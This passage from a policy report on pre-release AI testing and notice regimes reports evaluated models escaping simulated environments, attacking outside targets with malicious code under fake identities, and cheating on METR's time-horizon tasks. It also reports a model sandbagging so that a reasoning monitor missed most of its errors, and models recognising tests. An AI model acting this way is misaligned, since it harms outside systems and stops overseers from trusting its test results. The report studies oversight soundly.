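However, a worrying result does not necessarily stop a launch. UK AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some runs it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented fake identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these results in the system card for the model it was releasing.

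The clearest delay linked to government review was the 13-day limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials had also forced Anthropic's Mythos 5 offline, and on the day the GPT-5.6 release began, they let Anthropic return it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government does not appear to have published test results that explain either decision, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found a specific problem or were just being cautious.

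### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What a tester can learn |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the model behaves with its safeguards on |
| A version without safeguards | What it might do if someone got past them |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance, if the reasoning is honest |
| Some internal data, and fine-tuning | More precise estimates, and what further training could bring out |
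| Full internal access | Hidden behaviour that questions alone may miss |

Refusals make the results of ordinary queries hard to interpret. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge for making biological weapons, below the expert level of 80%. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies between these two scores, and testing a version trained without refusals would help narrow the range.

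Visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can reveal cheating and deliberate underperformance, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra hid deliberate errors only on instruction, but a model that did so unprompted could appear much less capable than it was.

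Testers can rely less on the reasoning if they can see inside the model. Charnock and colleagues call this grey-box access. It lets testers see some of the model's internal activity and the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it, while one who can see the probabilities may notice it much sooner. Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, which is particularly useful before an open-weight release because anyone could do the same afterwards.

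White-box access lets testers view and change all the model's internal activity. They can look for signs of lying, or alter the model to bring out behaviour that questions alone don't reveal. They don't need their own copy of the weights, because the developer can provide this access through an API or on its premises.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that ordinary queries may be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. They recommend white-box access for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. A government that wanted to block models based on its own tests would therefore need much deeper access than one that only wanted a warning.

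Better access doesn't always produce a clear answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's full reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark results to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

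### Would 14, 30 or 90 days be enough?

Trump's June order allows a review of up to 30 days. The government had earlier considered 90 days, and Anthropic's voluntary research pause lasts 14 days. The developer in the earlier example releases its model to the public on 1 September 2027. If all three periods ran up to that date, they would work out as follows.

| Window | Working days | Officials get the model | What they could probably do |
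|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 18 August | Run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses |
| 30 days | 22 | 2 August | Adapt some tests and repeat important ones |
| 90 days | About 64 | 3 June | Build new tests, report problems and check the fixes |

A 14-day window is longer than most of the documented tests but half the Code's minimum. The 21 days in Senator Warner's bill would give testers 15 working days, also below the minimum. Thirty days would meet the minimum but leave the developer almost no time to respond before launch, unless testers reported problems as they found them.

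A 90-day window would suit a careful investigation much better, but it is longer than the gap between some major releases. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, released GPT-6 Astra 69 days later, and released two smaller GPT-6 models 19 days after that. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. If every model needed a 90-day review, officials would often be testing two generations at once, or developers would have to slow down.

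Developers sometimes accept long delays. Anthropic has delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, and a company may be less patient with a government that can't explain what it is testing.

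The best compromise is probably a short review for most models and a longer one for large jumps in ability. Governments could also do more of the testing between launches. METR tried this approach in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. A regular assessment like this need not delay any release, and it covers models that developers keep in-house.

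### Limits that more time does not remove

Models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that, at one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 51% at the maximum setting. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently with real users. Because of this problem and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

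A model that mentions tests less often isn't necessarily easier to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned them far less than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It might have recognised fewer tests or recognised them without writing it down.

Testers with more time can build more realistic tests, but realism only partly prevents models from suspecting a test. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 real tasks from its own staff, and Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of them. Bad behaviour still matters when a model suspects a test. UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents, models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

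A longer window also makes it more likely that the model will change while outsiders are testing it. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. With a 90-day window, officials in the example would get the model only 11 days after training ended, when the developer might still be adjusting its behaviour and safeguards. They could use the early version to prepare their tests and then repeat the most important ones on the final model.

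Developers also add new tools after release. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An agent that runs continuously has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that waits for questions, so test results from before the launch may no longer apply. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or new tools could bring out abilities that its testers missed.

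Testers also can't judge a company's internal safeguards from the model alone. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour. It would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

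### Leaks, theft and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A tester who can fine-tune a model and examine its safeguards learns how to defeat them, and criminals could use that information if it leaked. A tester who sees token probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An attacker with full internal access might even reconstruct some of the weights. Testers who work with several companies could also accidentally pass on trade secrets.

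Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give each tester only the access they need, and close accounts automatically when the work ends. It can also require confidentiality agreements, screen staff, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Secure computing systems could eventually let testers examine a model without seeing its secrets, but they are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops to match each kind of access to its risks and to measures that reduce them.

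Some protections make testing less independent. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping a record of everything testers do, while the EU's rules let officials demand that a developer turn such logging off. Confidentiality agreements can also limit what the public learns. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR's conclusions did not change. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government tester with its own legal powers would be in a stronger position.

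Testing also takes time from engineers preparing for a launch. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce that burden, and testers who start with deeper access may need fewer runs. These measures don't help if the tester lacks staff, which may be true of the AI Office.

The tests themselves can also cause harm. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test with internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic then paused some external cyber tests and tightened containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Tighter containment may not be enough, since Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an external tester's closed environment to read files outside it. For its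 hacking exercise with Astra, UK AISI simulated every tool and connected none to a real network. This is much safer, but it gives the model more chances to notice that the situation isn't real.

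## What have notice periods achieved in other industries?

In 1976 Congress passed laws requiring US companies to notify officials before completing a large merger, manufacturing a new chemical or selling many kinds of medical device. Merger notices have worked best, largely because officials can demand more data, extend the waiting period and ask a court to block the deal. Companies usually sent chemical notices to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) without safety test results, and the agency has missed most of its deadlines since Congress required it to decide on every new chemical. Device notices gradually became a form of approval.

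| | What the company files | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Financial data and planning documents | The merger can go ahead, usually after 30 days |
| Chemicals | Expected uses and volumes, and any test data the company has | Production could begin after 90 days until 2016, but must now wait for a decision |
| Medical devices | A comparison with a device already on sale | Sales could begin after 90 days until 1990, but must now wait for clearance |

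### Merger notices

Before 1976, officials learned of most mergers from the press. Rivals could merge quietly, combine their operations and then drag out any lawsuit. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*). Lawyers compared undoing such a merger to unscrambling an egg, and retrieving a model's weights after people have downloaded them is even harder.

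Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the buyer and seller must both notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. According to the FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024), the companies must supply financial data, their planning documents for the deal and details of where their businesses overlap. They must also swear that they intend to complete the merger, so that officials don't waste time on hypothetical ones.

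If officials need more information, they send a "second request", which usually extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. Officials cannot block the merger themselves and must ask a federal court to stop it. On 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after the companies certified that they had answered their second requests (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*).

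Officials look closely at few of the mergers reported to them. In fiscal year 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals and officials sent 41 second requests for information, according to the National Law Review. That is about one request for every 49 deals, and officials let nearly all the others proceed after a short wait. The FTC counted 18 enforcement actions that year, at least one of them against a merger that nobody had reported under the Act.

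An AI law could work the same way. To launch on 1 September 2027, the developer in the earlier example would have to give notice by 2 August. Suppose officials asked for more data on 31 August and the developer took 40 days to supply it. The second 30-day wait would then end on 9 November. A developer that answered faster could launch sooner, so it would have a reason to cooperate.

Officials may find it hard to ask for more information once a notice system is running. In 2023, the FTC proposed a merger form that it estimated would take 144 hours to complete, up from 37 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*). It adopted a new form in 2024, but a federal court ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority, and the old form returned in March 2026 (Squire Patton Boggs, *HSR Update*, 2026). The FTC's appeal is on hold until the end of December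 (Epstein Becker Green, *HSR Form Dispute*, 2026). Legislators who start with a short AI notice and expect officials to require test results later would need to write that power into the law.

### What happened when smaller mergers became exempt

In 2001 Congress raised the minimum size for reporting a merger from $15 million or less to $50 million, without changing which mergers were legal. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change to measure the effect of notification.

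Wollmann compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. If a recession or a change of president had caused investigations to drop, they should have dropped in both groups. The averages below come from Wollmann's (2018) *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*.

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
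| Notifications of them | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of them | 160 | 12 |
| Larger mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notifications of them | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of them | 286 | 250 |

Before the change, officials investigated about one in 13 of the smaller mergers. Afterwards they investigated fewer than one in 130, although they could still legally challenge any of them. The rate for larger mergers stayed at nearly one in five. The figures for unreported mergers are partly estimated, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count and doubled it to account for the FTC's investigations. An error in that estimate could hardly explain such a large drop.

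Wollmann then checked whether companies had changed their behaviour. Mergers between companies in the same industry are more likely to reduce competition than other mergers, so the companies planning them had the most to gain from avoiding scrutiny. Same-industry mergers rose sharply relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals, but not among larger deals. Wollmann estimated that the exemption led to about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. The result barely changed when he left out software companies or deals worth more than $150 million.

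The total number of small mergers fell over the period, so the 324 are mergers beyond the number Wollmann would otherwise have expected. He attributes them to weaker deterrence. Before 2001, some rivals didn't try to merge because they expected officials to stop them. They went ahead once officials were unlikely to hear of the merger.

Companies also became more secretive. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* finds that the number of deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices by the end of the period. Antitrust lawyers had been warning clients that a public announcement could alert officials to a merger they might otherwise miss. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* also cites evidence of deals bunching around the reporting threshold, although the law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid reporting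 it.

### Did the unreported mergers do harm?

Stapp accepted that the threshold had changed merger activity but argued that Wollmann had not shown any harm to competition. The study's industry categories were far broader than real markets, so two companies in the same category might not compete at all. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases used for comparison, the category was at least 100 times the size of the affected market. Officials also blocked few mergers, an average of 13 a year before the change and nine after, so the data could not show much about blocking. Wollmann himself had written that the findings did not establish which threshold was best.

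Wollmann later studied the dialysis industry in much more detail. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics close to home, and a merger of two small clinics can leave a town with no choice of provider. His *How to Get Away with Merger* examined about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017. Companies had to report only half of them. When a reportable purchase would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for purchases exempt from reporting, even when they created a local monopoly.

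After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose by four points from 64%. Wollmann estimated that requiring notice of every purchase would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The estimate relies on a model of how patients, clinics and officials would have behaved, and it excludes the cost of the companies' paperwork.

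The dialysis study answers much of Stapp's criticism for that industry. It is weaker evidence about other industries, because the government sets most dialysis prices and clinics compete mainly on quality. Like Wollmann, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* found a shift towards same-industry deals after 2001. It also found a shift towards larger deals, and the effects differed sharply between manufacturing and services.

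### Merger notices as a guide for AI

The merger evidence is a good reason to be careful about thresholds. A small clinic chain can dominate a town, and a small model trained for biology could be dangerous in its field. If the EU raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the AI Office would probably examine far fewer of the models below the new threshold, even though it could still designate them, just as the FTC can still challenge small mergers.

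Officials need less help finding new frontier models than finding thousands of small mergers, because only a few companies build these models and they usually announce their launches. Officials would learn much more from notice of models that developers keep for internal use, which outsiders can't easily see.

The deterrent effect may also be weaker for AI. Antitrust law already prohibited mergers that substantially reduced competition, so companies had a reason to fear scrutiny. No general US federal law prohibits the release of a dangerous model. The EU does require developers to reduce systemic risks, so scrutiny could be a stronger deterrent there. Harm can also come earlier with AI, because a model can cause it during testing, whereas a merger usually can't harm customers until it is complete.

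### Chemical notices without test data

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical, how the company will make it, how much the company expects to produce and what people will use it for. The company must include any test data it already has, but the original Act did not generally require it to run tests first.

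The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results after more than 25 years. According to its report *Chemical Regulation* (2005), most notices contained no test data, and only about 15% contained health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or took more than a year, so companies had little reason to run them voluntarily.

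The EPA had to estimate the risks itself, using computer models that compared each new chemical with tested chemicals of similar molecular structure. The models predicted some effects better than others. In one industry study of polymers, the predictions were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth. Officials believed that the models usually erred on the side of caution, and used them to choose the roughly 20% of notices that got a detailed review.

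The EPA could require tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it. It often lacked the data to show either. GAO found the same problem with older chemicals. About 62,000 were already in use when reviews began in 1979, and the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them.

Even a good review could go out of date, because after it ended a company could make more of the chemical or sell it for new uses without telling the EPA, unless the agency had written a specific rule for that chemical. About 95% of notices also contained information that companies claimed was confidential, which the EPA generally could not share with state regulators or foreign governments.

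The interim rules of the 2023 US order on AI also required only existing test results. But leading AI developers test their models extensively for their own reasons and publish many of the results. Well over 15% of AI notices would therefore probably include test data, though not necessarily on the most dangerous abilities.

A legislature could require particular tests, but these are easier to specify for chemicals than for AI models. A toxicologist can give animals a measured dose and compare the effects with decades of earlier studies. AI testers have no equally settled methods. Officials could estimate a new model's abilities from its training compute and its predecessors, much as the EPA compares molecules, but they could use the estimate only to decide what to test first.

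### A decision on every new chemical

In 2016 Congress changed the Act so that a company could not make a new chemical until the EPA had formally decided on its risks, even if the decision was late.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of reviews within the 90-day limit. The EPA mainly blamed a shortage of staff and other resources. GAO agreed that staffing was a problem but criticised the agency for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep the staff it needed. Companies contributed to the delays when they sent the wrong information, and some had trouble knowing what to send. One manufacturer told GAO that the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, according to Manufacturing Dive.

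These figures don't measure how much the reform slowed reviews, because under the old rules the EPA could let a chemical through without making a formal decision, so meeting the deadline took less work. The problem has lasted, though. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) repeated the finding and concluded that the EPA needed a systematic way to manage and assess its performance.

An AI regulator would have far fewer products to review than a chemicals regulator. In 2005 GAO counted more than 700 new chemicals entering the market each year, whereas Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 models a year near the frontier. But each model would need more work than most chemicals, and the AI Office already has few evaluators. A legislature that requires a decision on every model should therefore fund the testers before the duty begins.

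Delay would also affect AI developers differently. A chemical company cannot start commercial production while it waits for a decision, but an AI developer has already built the model and could keep using it internally during the review, unless the law restricted that too.

### How the medical device notice became approval

The 1976 device law required many manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. This notice is called a 510(k), after the section of the law that requires it. The manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The riskiest new devices usually need full premarket approval instead, based on direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

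At first, a company could start selling a device after 90 days if the FDA had not responded. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 made companies wait for the FDA to confirm that the device was equivalent, although the process is still officially a notification.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k), compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval. Since 2002, manufacturers have paid fees that help fund reviewers, and the FDA has committed to performance targets in return. It now aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, but it doesn't count the days it spends waiting for a company to answer its questions. If the company takes 45 days to answer, a review counted as 90 days takes 135.

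Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees, which might spare an AI regulator some of the EPA's staffing problems. But a regulator that depends on these fees may feel pressure to put speed first, so legislators would need to set quality standards for reviews as well as deadlines.

Device recalls show that an equivalence check can miss serious dangers. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious harm or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had reached the market through a 510(k) equivalence check and 21 (19%) through full approval. Far more devices use the 510(k) route, so these shares do not mean that a typical 510(k) device is more dangerous.

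The stronger criticism concerns the comparison with an older device, which might never have had a proper safety review. For that reason, an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that a 510(k) generally could not establish that a device was safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the system, but Congress kept it. Small differences can also add up over a chain of comparisons, until the newest device has little in common with the first.

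AI regulators could make the same mistake if they let developers justify a model by comparing it with those already on sale. Each new model might add only a little risk, but after ten models the total increase could be large. Officials could avoid this by also testing every model against fixed limits, such as a maximum for how much it helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory task.

Device law deals with later changes better than the original chemical law did. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a plan for future changes, which is particularly useful for devices that contain AI. The manufacturer describes what it will change and how it will test the result, and once the FDA approves the plan, it can make those changes without filing again.

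A frontier developer could submit a similar plan for new tools or further training. This would suit small, predictable updates. It would be riskier for a general-purpose model than for a heart monitor, because a developer often can't predict what extra training will enable the model to do, and people use it for far more purposes.

Regulators conducting full device-style reviews would also struggle to keep up with AI releases. If they had started a 135-day review of GPT-5.6 on the day OpenAI previewed it, they would have finished more than two months after its successor came out.

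## Does notice without access give a regulator leverage?

Notice alone gives a regulator very little leverage over whether, when or how a developer releases a model, because the developer can send the notice and carry on as planned. Notice gives officials leverage when they also have another power, such as a right to test the model or delay its release, and need advance warning to use that power in time. Even without such a power, a notice can help officials prepare, and a developer that lies in one may be punished.

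### The argument that bare notice achieves nothing

Under bare notice, a developer must tell officials about a model but doesn't have to give them access, wait or get approval before releasing it. Critics can argue that officials then see only what the developer writes, can't check it and can't delay the release while they consider it. If so, the developer will release the same model on the same day as it would have without the duty.

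A bare notice contains very little information. The EU's version may contain only an estimate of training compute and a paragraph explaining it. But officials can learn more by comparing that estimate with the company's earlier models and with what rivals achieved at a similar size.

Regulators can check some claims in a notice, but not others, without running the model. Suppose a developer reports using 20,000 chips for 52 days, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a cloud company's records show 60,000 chips running for those 52 days, the true total is probably about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, far outside the 30% error that the European Commission accepts.

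Belfield describes a way to find unreported training runs. Auditors would send small cryptographic puzzles to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditors would not learn what it was computing.

Claims about what a model can do are much harder to check without access, because checking them requires running the model. Customers and researchers can test the model after launch and may expose a false claim, but by then officials have lost the chance to influence the release.

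Access only partly solves this. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. One company might call a model safe because it doesn't help experts with a biological weapon, while another might call it safe because it doesn't help novices with one. Lena proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible but leave them to developers.

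Critics are right that notice alone does not delay a model's release. But a power to stop a model is weak without notice, because officials can't use it on a model they have never heard of. The emergency powers in the AI Kill Switch Act have this weakness, since the bill would not require developers to announce new models.

Officials who hear about a model can also ask the developer to delay its release. They tried this with Anthropic in June 2026 and failed, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a similar request about GPT-5.6. The comparison proves little because the companies had different relationships with the government, but it is consistent with developers taking requests more seriously once officials have shown they can impose restrictions.

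### What a bare notice can still do

A notice can trigger other powers, just as a merger notice starts a waiting period. The EU's notice does less, but it shows the AI Office which models to ask about and sets the Code of Practice's deadline for a safety framework.

A duty to report also makes it easier to punish lies. A developer with no duty can stay silent, which is rarely an offence. The Frontier Act, the U.S. House bill, would forbid developers to knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in their public report on a model. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

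The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. Because the report is due by the day of release, a court might delay a launch until the developer had published it. This would give officials a little leverage even without access to the model, but only until the developer published an honest report, however alarming its contents.

Advance warning can also give officials time to prepare defences. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) gives this as the purpose of the 30 days in the June 2026 order, though officials would have access to the model during that time. With notice alone, they would know that a stronger model was coming but not which software it could break into. They could still schedule staff and urge organisations to install overdue security updates.

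Some organisations could do little with the warning. In a commentary on the White House order, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that many rural hospitals and local utilities had barely caught up with the best practices of a decade ago. Michelle Nie, also of CNAS, noted that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025.

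Notices also show officials who is building what, so they can plan their work and decide which companies to question. Under the Frontier Act, the Commerce Department would publish a list of large frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the bill's limits this way: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". Officials investigated far fewer small mergers after those mergers became exempt from notice, although they could still challenge any of them.

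A notice also leaves a record that whistleblowers and courts can compare with the facts. Suppose a developer reports 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and an employee has an internal log showing 9 × 10^25. The employee then only has to show that the reported number is wrong, whereas without a notice they would have to persuade officials that the company had been careless. The record also lets an honest developer prove what it told the authorities and when.

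### Verifying what developers declare

The open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 partly addressed this problem. According to Uuk, its signatories argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results as well as compute. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the three organisations behind the letter. The letter also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, proposed by Canada.

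Verifying compute would matter most for models near the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.3 × 10^25 avoids the duty. One that reports 3 × 10^26 instead of 5 × 10^26 gains much less, because the systemic-risk duties apply either way. For the largest models, officials would learn more by checking the evaluation results, but they would need access to do that.

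Regulators would also need enough staff. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams could see how a company chose its tests as well as the results it reported, but keeping them permanently at several companies would occupy a large part of a staff that size.

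### Would the threat of a fine be enough?

A large fine may not change a release date, as an example with invented figures shows. A developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion. Officials learn of its new model and conclude that the safeguards break the law. The developer could fix them in 30 days, but each day of delay would cost it $5 million, or $150 million in total. If it releases the model anyway, it faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. It puts the chance of the maximum fine at 10% and, for simplicity, ignores smaller fines. Its expected fine is therefore $120 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

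| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait 30 days and fix the safeguards | 30 × $5 million = $150 million |
| Release now and risk the fine | 10% × $1.2 billion = $120 million |
| Release now and risk the fine plus a 90-day withdrawal order | $120 million + 10% × 90 × $5 million = $165 million |

If a fine is the only risk, the developer expects to save $30 million by releasing the unsafe model. The fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above 12.5%, or above 25% if officials usually imposed half the maximum.

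The developer's choice changes if officials can also take the model off the market. A 90-day order would cost the developer $450 million in lost business, so a 10% chance of one adds $45 million to the expected cost of releasing now. Waiting is cheaper than releasing now if the chance of an order is above about 7%.

A power to hold the model before launch would be stronger still, because the developer could no longer lawfully release it first and contest the regulator's objections afterwards. Each extra day of review would cost the developer $5 million, so it would want to answer questions quickly. Officials would also not have to withdraw a model that customers already relied on, or try to withdraw one whose weights people had already copied.

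Fines work much better for enforcing the notice itself. If preparing a notice costs $100,000 in staff time, a 1% chance of the maximum fine, worth $12 million, should be more than enough to make the developer send it. A regulator that relies on fines can therefore expect to hear about most models but may struggle to delay any.

Daily fines can also work if they exceed the daily profit from breaking the law. For this developer, the Frontier Act's maximum of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would be twice the cost of obeying. The minimum daily fines in the two Senate bills, $1 million and $100,000, would be too low on their own.

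A real company would also consider the risk of lawsuits, damage to its reputation and lost government contracts, which make waiting more attractive. But a delay could cost it far more than $5 million a day if a rival launched first and took its customers.

### The regimes compared

The grid below shows what each regime gives officials on paper.

| Regime | Notice | Access to the model | Power to delay release | Sanction |
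|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of knowing the threshold will be met | On demand, but disputed before release | Urgent orders for an apparent breach, also disputed before release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training plans and existing test results | None | None | Fines of up to $10,000, and criminal penalties |
| US framework of 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None in the order | None in the order |
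| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary | None | None |
| China | Filing before a service opens | Officials test the service | Service stays closed until officials accept it | Warnings and suspension of the service |
| California and New York (from 2027) | Public report by release | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York |
| South Korea | Safety results, with no release deadline | Company records | Orders to stop a breach | Up to 30 million won |
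| Secure AI Development Act (US bill) | Comes with access | 21 days before release | 21 days, with no extension | At least $100,000 a day |
| Frontier Act (US bill) | Report by release | Private auditors and verifiers | Emergency orders of up to 45 or 90 days | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order |

Of the regimes in force, only China's clearly combines all four before release, and its officials mainly use them to control the content of models' output. The EU has the broadest powers over frontier models, if those powers apply before release, but it does not appear to have used the strongest ones. The 2026 US framework gives officials almost no formal power, yet they delayed one frontier model and forced two others offline that summer.

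### Access without a duty, and powers from other laws

In 2026, European officials got access to frontier models although no law required companies to give it, but on the companies' timetable. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier contrasted OpenAI, which was "proactively offering" access, with Anthropic, which had not reached that stage. Regnier avoided the question of whether the Commission had requested access to Anthropic's Mythos.

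Voluntary access also gives testers little control over what happens after testing. Testers with no power over a launch, such as UK AISI with GPT-6 Astra, depend on the developer or another authority to act on their findings.

The export controls on Anthropic gave officials plenty of leverage, but the controls were imprecise, since the models went offline for everyone. According to Transformer, Amazon had apparently reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had not used a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger.

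One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. Advance notice is supposed to give the government time for that work. If officials had used the weeks before the launch to repair their systems, they might have had less reason to withdraw the model afterwards.

Developers also had no way to prepare for these interventions. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Officials could therefore influence when a company released a model and who received it, but had much less influence over the model's safety, because the company didn't know what to fix.

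### Notification first and approval later

Belfield makes the best case for starting with notice. Officials can't regulate training runs they don't know about, and they need experience before they can write sensible rules for approving runs. The burden is small because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and each does only one or two a year. These companies already assess risks when planning a run, so sharing the assessment would add little work. The later approval stage would resemble what regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

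Belfield also proposes leverage that doesn't depend on release. Governments could allow only companies that take part in the system to build up large numbers of advanced chips. A company that refused to give notice would then struggle to train its next model. This would work only while frontier training needs huge numbers of scarce chips, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the plan.

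The main risk is that the later stages never take effect. President Trump revoked the 2023 US duty less than 15 months after President Biden created it, and Congress took 40 years to require a decision on every new chemical. Legislators could reduce this risk by including the later stages, with dates, in the first law.

### Approval now

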